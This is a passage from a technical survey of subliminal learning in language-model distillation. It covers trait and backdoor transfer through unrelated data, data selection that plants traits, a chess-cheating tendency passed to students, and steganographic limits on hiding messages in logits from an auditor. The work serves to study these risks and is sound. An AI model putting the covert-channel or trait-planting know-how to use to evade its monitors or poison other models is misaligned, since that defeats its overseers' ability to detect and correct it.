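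The effective rank of the table gives a rough idea of how many separate patterns it contains:

effective rank = exp(−Σ sₖ log sₖ)

where sₖ is the k-th squared singular value divided by the sum of all of them. If all 30 teachers had the same effect on their students up to a scaling factor, the effective rank would be 1. If each teacher raised only its own colour, all by the same amount, it would be 30. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, it was 1.09 early in training, when nearly all the students were simply becoming less likely to answer "blue", the original model's usual choice. By the end, it had risen to 4.74.

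An effective rank of about 5 suggests that ordinary training produces far fewer separate changes in preference than the size of the hidden state would allow. It doesn't limit students to five colours, because five numbers can distinguish many more than five cases, just as two coordinates can locate any number of points on a map. The measure also gives most weight to the largest effects, so it can miss small differences that careful analysis of the student's probabilities could detect.

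Traits can also interfere with each other. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers two favourite colours at once and chose the pairs by whether their vectors pointed in similar or opposite directions. When the vectors were opposed, 58% of students liked one colour more than a control student did and the other less. This happened with 22% of the similar pairs.

Zhao and Zhong also checked which measurements made before training best predicted transfer. The effect of adding the teacher's vector to the original model correlated with actual transfer at 0.35 to 0.81 across 12 settings, while measures based on entangled tokens correlated at −0.13 to 0.44. The steering-vector account therefore predicts transfer through numbers better than token entanglement does, although these correlations do not establish cause.

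### Are shared starting weights needed?

In the digit network, a student that matched only a few auxiliary logits had to start from the teacher's weights for transfer to occur. Madl's masked preferences did not require this. In all eight comparisons, a student built from a separately trained version of Pythia-410M learned the favoured token at least as well as a copy of the teacher's base model. Coverage, the cosine that had predicted transfer in the digit network, was a quarter as high for the separately trained student, so anyone relying on it would have wrongly judged that student safer.

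Madl then used an independently trained student, RedPajama-INCITE-3B, which differs from Pythia in size and training data but uses the same tokenizer. The average probability over 12 masked tokens was 0.58, compared with 0.53 for students that shared the teacher's starting weights. The preference also passed, less strongly, to a recurrent network, which lacks the attention layers of the other models.

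The likely reason is that models trained on similar text arrange their tokens in similar ways. Madl compared each token's 40 nearest neighbours in the two versions of Pythia. On average, 66% of the tokens on either list were on both, and the figure for Pythia and RedPajama was 68%. When the student raises the probabilities of the neighbours of "seven" in its own vocabulary, it therefore raises much the same words as the teacher did. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiment, steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters also worked in the 8-billion-parameter model after a conversion between the models' hidden states.

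To test whether the output layer makes the difference, Madl replaced it with random auxiliary outputs inside a pretrained model. Sharing the teacher's starting weights then mattered again. With all 16 sets of random outputs, students that shared them learned more of the preference than students that didn't, although the average probabilities were low for both groups (0.048 and 0.016, respectively). This fits Brockers and colleagues' finding that transfer between digit networks depends on compatible output weights. Pretrained language models with the same tokenizer seem to acquire fairly compatible output weights on their own.

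Results from less extreme teachers are mixed. Tang and colleagues found that soft labels passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when the animal names were left in the loss. Almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M when the names were removed. Shared starting weights are therefore not needed to pass on a strong preference whose words have close neighbours, but they may still matter for a milder preference when the words that best reveal it are missing.

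Some signals may also depend on accidental features of a particular model. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer through number sequences became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The noise should have weakened the signal if it came only from meaningful associations the model had learned.

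### Behaviour that depends on the situation

A preference for "seven" makes one token more likely almost everywhere. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, is more complicated because it depends on what the user has said. Madl measured it as the increase in a model's agreement with false claims minus the increase in its agreement with true ones, so a model that says "yes" more often regardless of whether the claim is true does not score as more sycophantic.

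Madl trained a version of Gemma-3-1B to agree with users' claims and used it as the teacher. The student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on prompts that contained such claims, but the loss excluded words like "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong". The student acquired 0.63 of the teacher's effect. Also excluding the neighbours of those words lowered this only to 0.59, whereas the same step had almost eliminated the preference for a single token. Masking up to a thousand of the tokens that best predicted whether the teacher would agree did not remove the behaviour either.

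Madl located the change by swapping layers between the trained student and the original model. The student's inner layers combined with the original output layer kept the sycophancy, but the reverse combination had almost none. Results were similar with Qwen2.5, another model family, and with a teacher that contradicted users. The sycophancy also traced to the inner layers when a separate language model judged the students' written answers.

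The training prompts still contained claims for the student to agree with, so the data was related to the behaviour, and the test used only about 20 facts. Still, the test shows that masking an expected set of words, even with their neighbours, offers little protection against a behaviour that depends on context. A fixed shift in the last hidden state would change the logit for "yes" equally after true and false claims, so Madl's measure would cancel it out. The student must therefore have learned to respond differently to the two kinds of claim. How the soft labels conveyed this is mostly unknown. When Madl removed the part of the student's weight change that pointed towards the teacher's, 80% to 88% of the behaviour remained.

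## Do full distributions pass on more than sampled text?

Madl's student models learned from soft labels, but Cloud and colleagues first found subliminal learning in students trained only on text their teachers generated. In theory, a student should learn the same things from sampled text as from soft labels, only more slowly.

When a student trains on a token sampled from the teacher at temperature 1, using it as a hard label, the gradient on the student's logit is qᵢ − 1 for the sampled token and qᵢ for every other token, where qᵢ is the student's probability for token i. The teacher samples token i with probability pᵢ, so the average gradient is qᵢ − pᵢ, the same as the gradient from the soft label. A sampled token is therefore a noisy estimate of the soft label, and the noise averages out over enough samples.

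The noise can be very large compared with the signal. Suppose that a trait raises the probability of one token from 1.0% to 1.1%. Each sampled token either is that token or isn't, so a single reading has a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.1, which is 100 times the shift. An observer who tolerates a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the shift needs

n ≈ [1.645 × (√(0.010 × 0.990) + √(0.011 × 0.989)) / 0.001]² ≈ 112,000

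sampled tokens, where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail. With the soft label, one reading to three decimal places is enough for an observer who knows the original probability.

A student gains far less than a factor of 112,000 from soft labels. A real trait shifts many tokens at once, so sampled text offers more evidence than this example suggests. Even with exact probabilities, the student also needs many small training steps and varied contexts.

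### Animal preferences by both routes

Tang and colleagues tested both kinds of label on small language models. For hard labels, they fine-tuned teachers on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the chosen animal. The teachers then wrote number sequences, and each student trained on 10,000 of them. For soft labels, the teachers learned their preference from about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned the animal's popularity in passing. The student wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its full distribution at every position. Tang and colleagues excluded continuations that mentioned animals.

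Soft labels produced strong transfer with less training than hard labels. After training on about 5,000 continuations, every soft-label student gave its teacher's animal a higher probability than its control did. The median gain ranged from 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the animal. In one series of hard-label runs, students of 102 teachers that preferred dogs gained an average of 7 points after one pass through the 10,000 sequences and 28 points after ten.

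The soft-label students also needed few distinct texts. Tang and colleagues fixed the training at 625 steps of 32 texts and drew those texts from pools of 64 to 20,000. A few hundred texts, reused many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Repetition probably works well here because a soft label gives the teacher's exact probabilities in each context, while repeating a sampled text only shows the student the same random draws again.

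Preferences passed between many kinds of models through hard labels, but unevenly. The table gives the share of students that preferred the animal more strongly than any control student did, and the gains among those students.

| Teacher and student (hard labels) | Students above every control | Median gain, points | Largest gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
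| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training data | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same training data | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
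| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row is far above chance. Tang and colleagues trained students on soft labels, varying the starting weights, data order and training data of Pythia-sized models, and every student had a stronger preference than its control. Pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

These results don't isolate the effect of label type. The hard-label percentages cover a wide range of training settings, including poor ones, while the soft-label students all used the same settings. The teachers also acquired their preferences differently, and the soft-label texts were longer (up to 128 tokens, compared with 40). Most importantly, a full distribution includes the probability of "bear" at every position, even when the text never mentions bears. Removing animal names from the loss greatly weakens transfer,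 so the advantage of soft labels comes partly from training the student directly on the animal's name.

Much of the signal in the number sequences came from how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues counted the first numbers in a teacher's sequences, then built new sequences by drawing every number independently with those frequencies, which removed any connection between a number and its neighbours or the prompt. The new sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across responses greatly weakened transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so other models may depend more on the order of the numbers.

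### One token in place of the distribution

Madl's masked-token experiments offer a closer comparison because the student's task stayed the same and only the label changed. Averaged over six favoured tokens, students gave the masked token a probability of 0.55 when trained on soft labels and 0.51 when trained only on the teacher's most likely token. Transfer still occurred when Madl replaced the distribution with a single sampled token.

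The top-token result is more surprising than the sampled-token result, because sampled tokens reflect the whole distribution on average, while the top token does not show how the teacher ranks the others. But these teachers' preferences were so strong that they probably changed the top token in many places. Madl concludes that the top tokens themselves carried the signal, so it did not depend on the small probabilities of lower-ranked tokens.

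A weaker preference can also change the top token if two candidates are nearly tied. Suppose a teacher that likes owls gives "42" a probability of 30.1% and "57" 30.0%, and a teacher that likes cats gives the reverse. Under greedy decoding, where a model always writes its most likely token, the first teacher writes "42" and the second writes "57". When one candidate has a clear lead, both teachers write the same token, so the text carries no information about their preferences.

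In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues call the tokens where the teachers differ "divergence tokens". They report that excluding these tokens from training removes most of the transfer. Fine-tuning a single early layer of the student was enough for transfer, while small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. A soft label records the teacher's small shifts at every position, whereas greedy text records only those that change the most likely token.

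### How weak evidence adds up

Most individual number sequences say almost nothing about owls, yet thousands of them can change a student's preference. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain this with the low-rank structure that Golowich and colleagues had found in tables of logits. They assume that the log-probability of a response r, given a prompt p and a system prompt s, is approximately the inner product of two vectors:

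log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

The vector φ(s) depends only on the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) only on the prompt and response. Let v be φ(s) for the system prompt "You really love owls" minus φ for an empty one. Then v represents the effect of the owl prompt, and

log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p) ≈ v · ψ(p, r)

If a list of numbers is slightly more likely under the owl prompt, its ψ vector has a small positive product with v. In lecture notes on the paper, Syla and Li (2026) show that training a student on many such lists makes them all more likely by shifting the student's default φ, the one for an empty system prompt, towards the sum of their ψ vectors. If that sum has a positive product with v, the student should start to behave as if it had the owl prompt.

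The earlier example shows how weak the evidence from a single token can be. When a token's probability rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, each appearance of that token adds log 1.1, or 0.095 nats, in favour of the trait, and each appearance of any other token subtracts about 0.001. The average over text sampled from the teacher is +0.00005 nats per token. This is the KL divergence between the teacher with the trait and the teacher without it, so it cannot be negative. Over 112,000 tokens it adds up to 5.5 nats, or odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of the trait.

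Aden-Ali and colleagues used this idea to plant traits without having a teacher write any text. They started with an ordinary preference dataset, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. They scored every example by how much a chosen system prompt increased a model's preference for the preferred response, and kept the highest-scoring examples. When the system prompt demanded Spanish, students trained on the selected data answered in Spanish, even though the data contained none. The method also produced animal preferences and an "evil ruler" persona, and the effects carried over to other model families.

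The explanation also requires that fine-tuning hardly changes ψ and that different models have similar ψ vectors. The second assumption would help explain transfer between unrelated models. The argument predicts the direction in which a student moves, but not how far a given amount of text moves it.

### Watermarks as a measured signal

Watermarks allow a more controlled comparison because a detector can measure how much of the watermark the student has learned. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's text to make it identifiable. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 7B to imitate a watermarked copy of itself. One group of students matched the copy's soft labels on web text, and the other trained on text sampled from the copy. Both groups processed about 164 million tokens.

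In one type of watermark, a secret key determines a "green list" containing a quarter of the vocabulary, and the teacher adds a constant δ to the logits of those tokens. The list can be fixed or depend on the previous k tokens. A detector with the key counts green tokens and computes a p-value, the probability of finding at least that many in unmarked text. The table gives median p-values for texts of 200 tokens. A typical unmarked text has a p-value of 0.5, and smaller values mean a stronger watermark.

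| Watermark | Teacher | Student, soft labels | Student, sampled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed green list, δ = 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| List depends on 1 token, δ = 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| List depends on 2 tokens, δ = 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fixed green list, δ = 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| List depends on 1 token, δ = 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007 | 0.02 |
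| Aaronson's scheme, 2 tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Aaronson's scheme, 3 tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.1 | 0.006 |

Students learned green-list watermarks somewhat better from soft labels than from sampled text in four of the five settings. The complexity of the rule mattered much more than the type of label. When the green list depended on two previous tokens, the watermark was easy to detect in the teacher's text, but both students barely learned it. Training the soft-label student for five times as long, on more data, lowered its median p-value from 0.1 to 0.012, so it could learn the watermark, but only slowly.

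Sampled text worked better with the scheme by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. His scheme uses the key and the original probabilities to pick one token, and the watermarked distribution puts all its probability on that token. The soft label therefore contains no more information than the hard label. A third scheme also fixes each token this way, and sampled text usually taught it better too. Gu and colleagues suggest that this was because every sampled text followed the key from beginning to end, whereas the soft-label students were trained on ordinary web text.

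Students can also learn more than one such signal at once. When Gu and colleagues watermarked half of the sampled texts with one key and half with another, the student's own text carried both watermarks, though each was weaker than a single watermark would have been.

### Skills and conditional behaviour

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether unrelated data could pass on skills as well as simple signals such as favourite animals and fixed green lists. They fine-tuned a teacher, based on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words. The teacher then answered 11,000 general instructions, and the researchers removed anything that mentioned counting letters or spelling. Training a student on these sampled answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original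 model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student scored 59.8% and its teacher 95.2%. The best system prompt they tried raised the original model to only 29.8%. The skill did not pass to Nemotron, a model from another family, which scored 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

The original Qwen model could already count letters to some extent. To test a skill it lacked completely, Dubiński and colleagues generated a small random neural network with 420 parameters, which turned four whole numbers into four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn to predict the network's outputs, and its predictions eventually explained 92% of their variance. The teacher then wrote 250,000 lists of words and 10,000 answers to instructions, none of which contained digits.

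One student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, with digits and task-related words removed. Its answers explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 27% for the best linear formula. A second student, trained with the same settings on the sampled tokens, explained none of the variance but did learn the format of the answers. It always answered with four whole numbers, which the original model had done only 0.1% of the time.

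Experiments with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, suggest that more sampled text might have closed part of the gap. The teachers answered in French when a prompt contained a female name, and they then wrote number sequences for training students. Students trained on soft labels for 90,000 sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on other prompts. A student trained on 4.5 million sampled sequences first answered in French after about 3.4 million and reached 17.0% at its best. The fifty-fold difference in data is only a rough guide to the value of soft labels, because the two experiments also used different kinds of teachers and training settings.

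Dubiński and colleagues used soft labels again to pass on a tendency to cheat at chess. The teacher's number sequences contained nothing about chess, but its students tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The researchers did not report a matching run with sampled text, so this result doesn't show whether the full probabilities were necessary.

The evidence suggests that full distributions pass on preferences, simple watermarks and at least one backdoor faster than sampled text, which eventually has the same effect. Nobody has yet shown that sampled text eventually catches up for a new and complicated skill. Even if the two methods give equal gradients on average, a student with limited data and training time may be unable to learn a faint signal from sampled text.

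### Information the student leaves unused

A trait may be recoverable from sampled text even when the student fails to acquire it. The automated prompt search in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* shows this for teachers whose preference came from a system prompt. The search leaves the original model's weights unchanged. On average, the loss for a candidate prompt s is

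L(s) = H + D(p_teacher‖p_s)

where H is the entropy of the teacher's responses and p_s is the original model's distribution with prompt s. The divergence is zero for the prompt that the teacher actually had. Under mild conditions on the model, it is positive for every other prompt, so unlimited sampled text would identify the teacher's prompt exactly.

In practice, the search has to be approximate. It first uses gradient descent to find 128 vectors that work as a system prompt but don't correspond to words. Then it asks the model to put them into words, and builds a description one sentence at a time, choosing the candidates that best predict the data. Given 10,000 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the method named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 for the best existing method. For a teacher with the prompt "You love cats", the search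 produced a description of an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

The search also identified the teacher's trait from some datasets that had caused no subliminal learning in the student, so those sequences contained the preference even though standard training had failed to extract it. The researchers then either added meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only the student's embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into vectors. Both changes increased transfer, even in models that had previously shown none.

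Soft labels don't guarantee that a student will learn the trait either. Tang and colleagues used Pythia-160M checkpoints from different stages of pre-training as teachers and students. Teachers from step 2,000 passed their preference for bears to students from step 8,000 or later. Almost nothing passed in the other direction, although the later teachers had stronger preferences. This happened in all 33 sets of comparisons, and the student had access to the teacher's full distribution at every position.

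## How much could be sent before an auditor could notice?

A full output distribution can carry tens of thousands of bits, but a sender who used all of that capacity would produce outputs that look nothing like a normal model's. How much a sender can hide depends on how far the outputs can depart from normal before an auditor notices, and on how well the auditor knows what normal outputs look like. Researchers in steganography and radio communication have proved general limits for this problem, and we can apply them to logits.

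### Measuring detectability with KL divergence

Cachin's *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (2000) treats detection as a hypothesis test in which the auditor decides whether outputs come from the normal distribution P or from an altered distribution Q that carries a message. The auditor knows both distributions and everything else about the system except a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The auditor raises a false alarm with probability α and misses a message with probability β.

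Cachin measures security by the KL divergence D(P‖Q), because it limits every possible detector. A detector turns the outputs into a verdict of "message" or "no message", and no processing can increase the divergence between two distributions. The divergence between the verdicts on normal outputs and the verdicts on altered ones therefore cannot exceed D(P‖Q):

α log [α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) log [(1 − α)/β] ≤ D(P‖Q)

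Suppose the divergence is 0.02 nats. An auditor who never raises a false alarm misses at least 98% of messages, because the miss rate β must be at least e^(−0.02). Accepting a 5% false-alarm rate lets the auditor catch at most 10.6% of messages, compared with 5% by random guessing.

A simpler bound appears in a paper on hidden radio transmissions by Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. We can call 1 − α − β the auditor's advantage, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the best detector it equals the total variation distance between P and Q, or half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Pinsker's inequality then gives

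advantage ≤ √(D/2)

with D in nats. A divergence of 0.02 limits the advantage to 0.1.

If D is zero, the two distributions are identical and the auditor can only guess. Cachin calls this perfect security. It is possible if, for example, the normal outputs are uniformly random bits, because a message encrypted with a one-time pad (a random key as long as the message) is also uniformly random. But a proof of security depends on an accurate description of normal outputs, and Cachin points out that no prison warden would let inmates exchange random bits.

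Divergence adds up over independent outputs. In the previous section's example, where one token's probability rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, the total reaches 0.02 nats after about 400 sampled tokens. Until then, no auditor can have an advantage above 0.1. By Stein's lemma, which Cachin applies to this problem, the chance of missing the message at a fixed false-alarm rate shrinks exponentially with the number of outputs, so a change of fixed size is always detectable eventually.

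### Auditors with limited computing power

Cachin's bound holds even for an auditor with unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) makes the usual cryptographic assumption that the auditor has to finish in a reasonable time. The auditor can sample normal outputs freely and choose the hidden messages, and then has to decide whether a second source is normal or carries those messages. The system is secure if the auditor does at most negligibly better than guessing.

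Hopper and colleagues construct such a system without altering any output. The sender and receiver share the key to a pseudorandom function, which assigns every possible output a 0 or a 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. To send a 1, the sender draws a normal output and transmits it if its assigned bit is 1. Otherwise the sender draws again and transmits the second output whatever its bit. The receiver applies the same function to read the message. The receiver reads the wrong bit up to about three times in eight, so the sender also uses an error-correcting code.

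If the assignments were truly random, the transmitted outputs would have exactly the same distribution as ordinary outputs. An auditor who could detect the message could therefore tell the pseudorandom function from a random one, which cryptographers assume nobody can do in a reasonable time.

The method needs varied outputs, each with a probability below one half. The sender must also be able to rewind the source and sample again from the same point. Hopper and colleagues call this second requirement the weakest part of their constructions because a human writer, for example, may not be able to produce independent versions of the same message. A language model can easily do so by generating several continuations of one text. But if the arithmetic is exact, its full logits are the same every time, so the sender has nothing to choose from.

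### The square-root law

Most hiding methods change the distribution of the outputs slightly. Ker found in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* that the amount such methods can safely hide grows only with the square root of the number of objects the sender can use. Ker's later lecture slides, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010), give the simplest version of this law. It concerns n independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability p, except for m bits that the sender uses for a message, which are 1 with a different probability q. If m grows faster than √n, an auditor can make the rates of false alarms and missed detections as small as desired just by counting the ones. If m grows more slowly than √n, every detector becomes little better than guessing.

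For example, suppose a sender divides the possible next tokens into two sets, and the model would normally choose from the first set 51% of the time. The sender hides an encrypted bit by using its value to choose the set, so each set comes up 50% of the time. If the sender does this at every token, each token adds 0.0002 nats of divergence, and the total reaches 0.02 nats after 100 tokens.

In a longer text, the sender can use the secret key to pick a share f of the tokens and leave the others normal. The average change per token then shrinks by a factor of f, but the divergence shrinks by f². Keeping the total at 0.02 requires

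n × 0.0002 × f² = 0.02, so f = 10/√n

and the number of hidden bits, n f, is 10√n.

| Tokens of text | Share that carries a bit | Hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 |

The law holds because KL divergence is quadratic for small changes. Using half as many tokens halves the message but quarters the divergence per token.

Real outputs are rarely independent. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for sources in which each element depends on the one before, provided that the sender's changes are independent of one another. Ker and three colleagues tested the law on three real hiding methods in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), and Ker reports that the performance of detectors at the time followed it. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) treats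 the law as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect systems.

Bash and colleagues proved a similar law for radio. Their sender transmits a faint signal over a channel with Gaussian noise, and the auditor also listens through noise. The sender can transmit on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel while keeping the auditor's advantage below any chosen limit. If the sender transmits more, either the receiver makes errors or an auditor who measures the average power will notice. Steganographic codes can carry somewhat more, about √n log n bits, when the receiver has no noise and the outputs take a limited set of values.

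### Where the square-root law does not apply

The hidden message can grow in proportion to the output if the sender matches the normal distribution exactly. In the token example, every token could carry one bit with no divergence if each of the two sets had a probability of exactly 50%. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008) studies such systems. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* describes them as unlikely for photographs and other digital media, because neither the sender nor the auditor knows the source perfectly.

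Sampled text from a language model is much closer to the ideal, since whoever runs the model knows the exact probabilities of every token. *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Guo, Kann and colleagues, 2026) proves that text can carry a constant number of hidden bits per token if the model works on several tokens at once. In the paper's simplest example, each token is a fair choice between two candidates that the receiver doesn't know. The sender and receiver divide the vocabulary into two halves in advance. About half of all possible pairs have one candidate in each half, and the sender can signal by choosing between them. With suitable coding, the text carries 0.5 bits per token, and the auditor's advantage tends to zero as the text grows. The scheme needs one bit of secret key for each hidden bit.

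Real token probabilities make hiding information harder. In *Large Language Models Are Covert Channels*, Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024) hid random bits in text from Llama 2 7B by dividing the likely tokens into two sets of nearly equal probability. After they removed unlikely tokens, only one token remained at about 40% of positions, so those positions could carry no hidden bits. Elsewhere, they had to either skip the position or accept an uneven split. Even at 0.46 bits per token, their statistical test showed slight irregularities over about a million tokens.

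A similar exception exists for noisy channels. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, show that the message can grow in proportion to n if a silent channel looks the same as some mixture of signals. In their example, a silent channel produces +1 and −1 at random with equal probability, and a sender can match this pattern by transmitting +1 and −1 equally often in an order that depends on a secret key. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) adds channels that carry information in the timing of items in a queue, again with a long enough key.

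### Logits with an exact reference model

None of these works treats a model's logits as the channel. The three cases below and their numbers therefore come from applying the general theorems, not from published results about language models.

Suppose the auditor has an exact copy of the teacher without the message, knows every input, and sees the same numbers as the student. If the arithmetic is exactly reproducible, each input has only one normal set of logits, which the auditor can recompute and compare with the output. Any difference, even in the last digit, is impossible under normal operation, so the KL divergence is infinite. The auditor can then detect any change with no false alarms, which makes the covert capacity zero. Bash and colleagues note that the same is true of radio when the auditor's channel has no noise.

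These conditions are strict. The reference model must differ from the teacher only in the hidden change. If a developer has fine-tuned the teacher for a legitimate purpose, its outputs will differ from the original model's nearly everywhere, and the auditor will not know which differences matter. The arithmetic is also rarely reproducible. Chauvin and colleagues found that commercial models return slightly different log-probabilities for identical requests.

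### Logits with a noisy reference model

Suppose instead that random numerical errors add noise to every comparison with the reference model. Each value the student receives is the normal logit plus the message plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Both the auditor and the receiver subtract the normal logit and study what remains.

The sender's best message looks like additional Gaussian noise to anyone without the key. Let its variance be θσ², where θ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The auditor then has to tell noise of variance σ² from noise of variance (1 + θ)σ². For small θ, Wang and colleagues derive the divergence and the information rate per value:

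divergence = ½[θ − ln(1 + θ)] ≈ θ²/4 nats

rate = ½ ln(1 + θ) ≈ θ/2 nats

If the total divergence over n values may not exceed δ, then nθ²/4 = δ, so θ = 2√(δ/n). The total message is

n × θ/2 = √(nδ) nats

Wang and colleagues use the divergence in the other direction, D(Q‖P), but the two divergences are practically equal for such small signals. They also prove that no code can do better in the limit of large n. The result doesn't depend on the noise variance, because a sender facing louder noise can use a proportionally louder signal.

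For n = 10⁹ and δ = 0.02, the message can carry √(2 × 10⁷) ≈ 4,472 nats, or about 6,500 bits. Pinsker's inequality limits the auditor's advantage to 0.1, and the best detector would achieve about 0.08. The table shows how the message grows with n at the same δ.

| Values, n | Positions, at 4,096 values each | Signal strength relative to the noise | Hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 244 | 1.7% | 204 |
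| 10⁹ | 244,000 | 0.30% | 6,452 |
| 10¹² | 244 million | 0.05% | 204,000 |

The conversion to positions uses the 4,096-entry hidden state of Llama 3 8B. If the noise arises before the final layer, none of it would hide a message outside those 4,096 dimensions. Rounding in the final layer may add some independent noise to every logit, which would make more values usable per position.

A billion 16-bit values can hold 16 billion bits, of which the sender can safely use only about 6,500, or one in 2.5 million. That is still enough to specify about 650 preferences of 10 bits each, or several system prompts. By the formula, sending a single 10-bit preference takes about 2,400 values, fewer than one position supplies. But the formula is accurate only for large n, and getting the error rate down to 1% would take roughly ten times as many values, or about six positions.

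### What the calculation assumes

The sender and receiver need a secret key, because in this calculation the auditor sees the same values as the receiver and could otherwise decode the message too. Ker shows that in steganography the key must grow at least in proportion to the message, and *Low Probability of Detection Communication* gives a key length on the order of √n for noisy channels. According to the same survey, no key is necessary if the receiver's channel is better than the auditor's. That could happen in distillation if the student trains on full logits while the auditor sees only sampled text.

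The receiver has to decode optimally, which means comparing the data with an enormous number of possible signals, each far weaker than the noise. It also needs its own reference model to subtract the normal logits, because their ordinary variation would otherwise mask the message.

The sender has to know how noisy the auditor's comparison is, because a sender who overestimates the noise will use too strong a signal. Bash and colleagues show that if the sender cannot put any lower limit on the auditor's noise, the safe message grows more slowly than √n.

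The calculation also assumes that the noise arises after the sender has acted. A sender who can see the noise first could use the method by Hopper and colleagues, running the same input twice and passing on the output whose last digits encode the next bit. If the noise varies enough and is independent between runs, the noise in the chosen output looks normal to an auditor with limited computing power. The possible message length would then grow in proportion to the number of inputs, even if the auditor has a reference model.

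### Logits without a reference model

An auditor without a reference model has to judge the logits from general knowledge of language models. The auditor will still notice anything outside the 4,096-dimensional space, but within it has to predict what this particular teacher would normally have produced, perhaps using a similar model. Ker warns that statistical models of real data are very inaccurate, and Cachin calls the accuracy of such models the crucial issue for the whole theory.

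The auditor's prediction errors help the sender, because a receiver with its own reference model doesn't share them. In the derivation by Bash and colleagues, the message length is proportional to the auditor's noise variance divided by the receiver's. If the auditor's predictions are off by about 0.1 per logit and the receiver's by only 0.01, that ratio is 100, and the 6,500 bits become about 645,000.

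The square-root law can fail altogether if the auditor is unsure how large the errors normally are. Wang and colleagues point out that the sender and receiver can exploit this uncertainty. Suppose the auditor knows the noise variance only to within 1%, and the sender knows that the true value is at the bottom of this range. The sender can then add a signal with θ = 0.01, which the auditor cannot tell from slightly stronger noise. The signal carries about 0.005 nats per value however large n is, so a billion values carry about 7 million bits.

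Prediction errors between language models are neither Gaussian nor independent, so these figures show only how strongly the limit depends on what the auditor knows. A better model of normal outputs could change the limit by orders of magnitude.

### Why accidental traits are different

An accidental preference of 10 bits may be easy to detect even though a clever sender could hide 6,500. The covert capacity assumes that the message is encoded as efficiently as possible, and there is no reason to expect that of an accidental trait. A teacher that mentions owls in every sentence conveys only a few bits about its favourite animal, but anybody would notice the owls.

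An accidental trait has no secret key, so an auditor who suspects a love of owls can give the reference model the same preference, see how its logits change, and look for that pattern in the teacher's outputs. For a known pattern, the divergence per value is θ/2 instead of θ²/4. At the signal strength in the billion-value example, this raises the total divergence from 0.02 nats to 4,472. Even if the auditor's pattern had a correlation of only 0.1 with the real one, the divergence would still be about 45 nats, more than enough to search through 1,000 possible animals. The student's shared starting weights may help it pick up the trait, but an auditor with the same model has those weights too.

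The student is also a worse receiver than the one in the theorem, because gradient descent does not use a codebook. An accidental trait may therefore have to change the outputs much more than a well-coded message of the same length before the student learns it.

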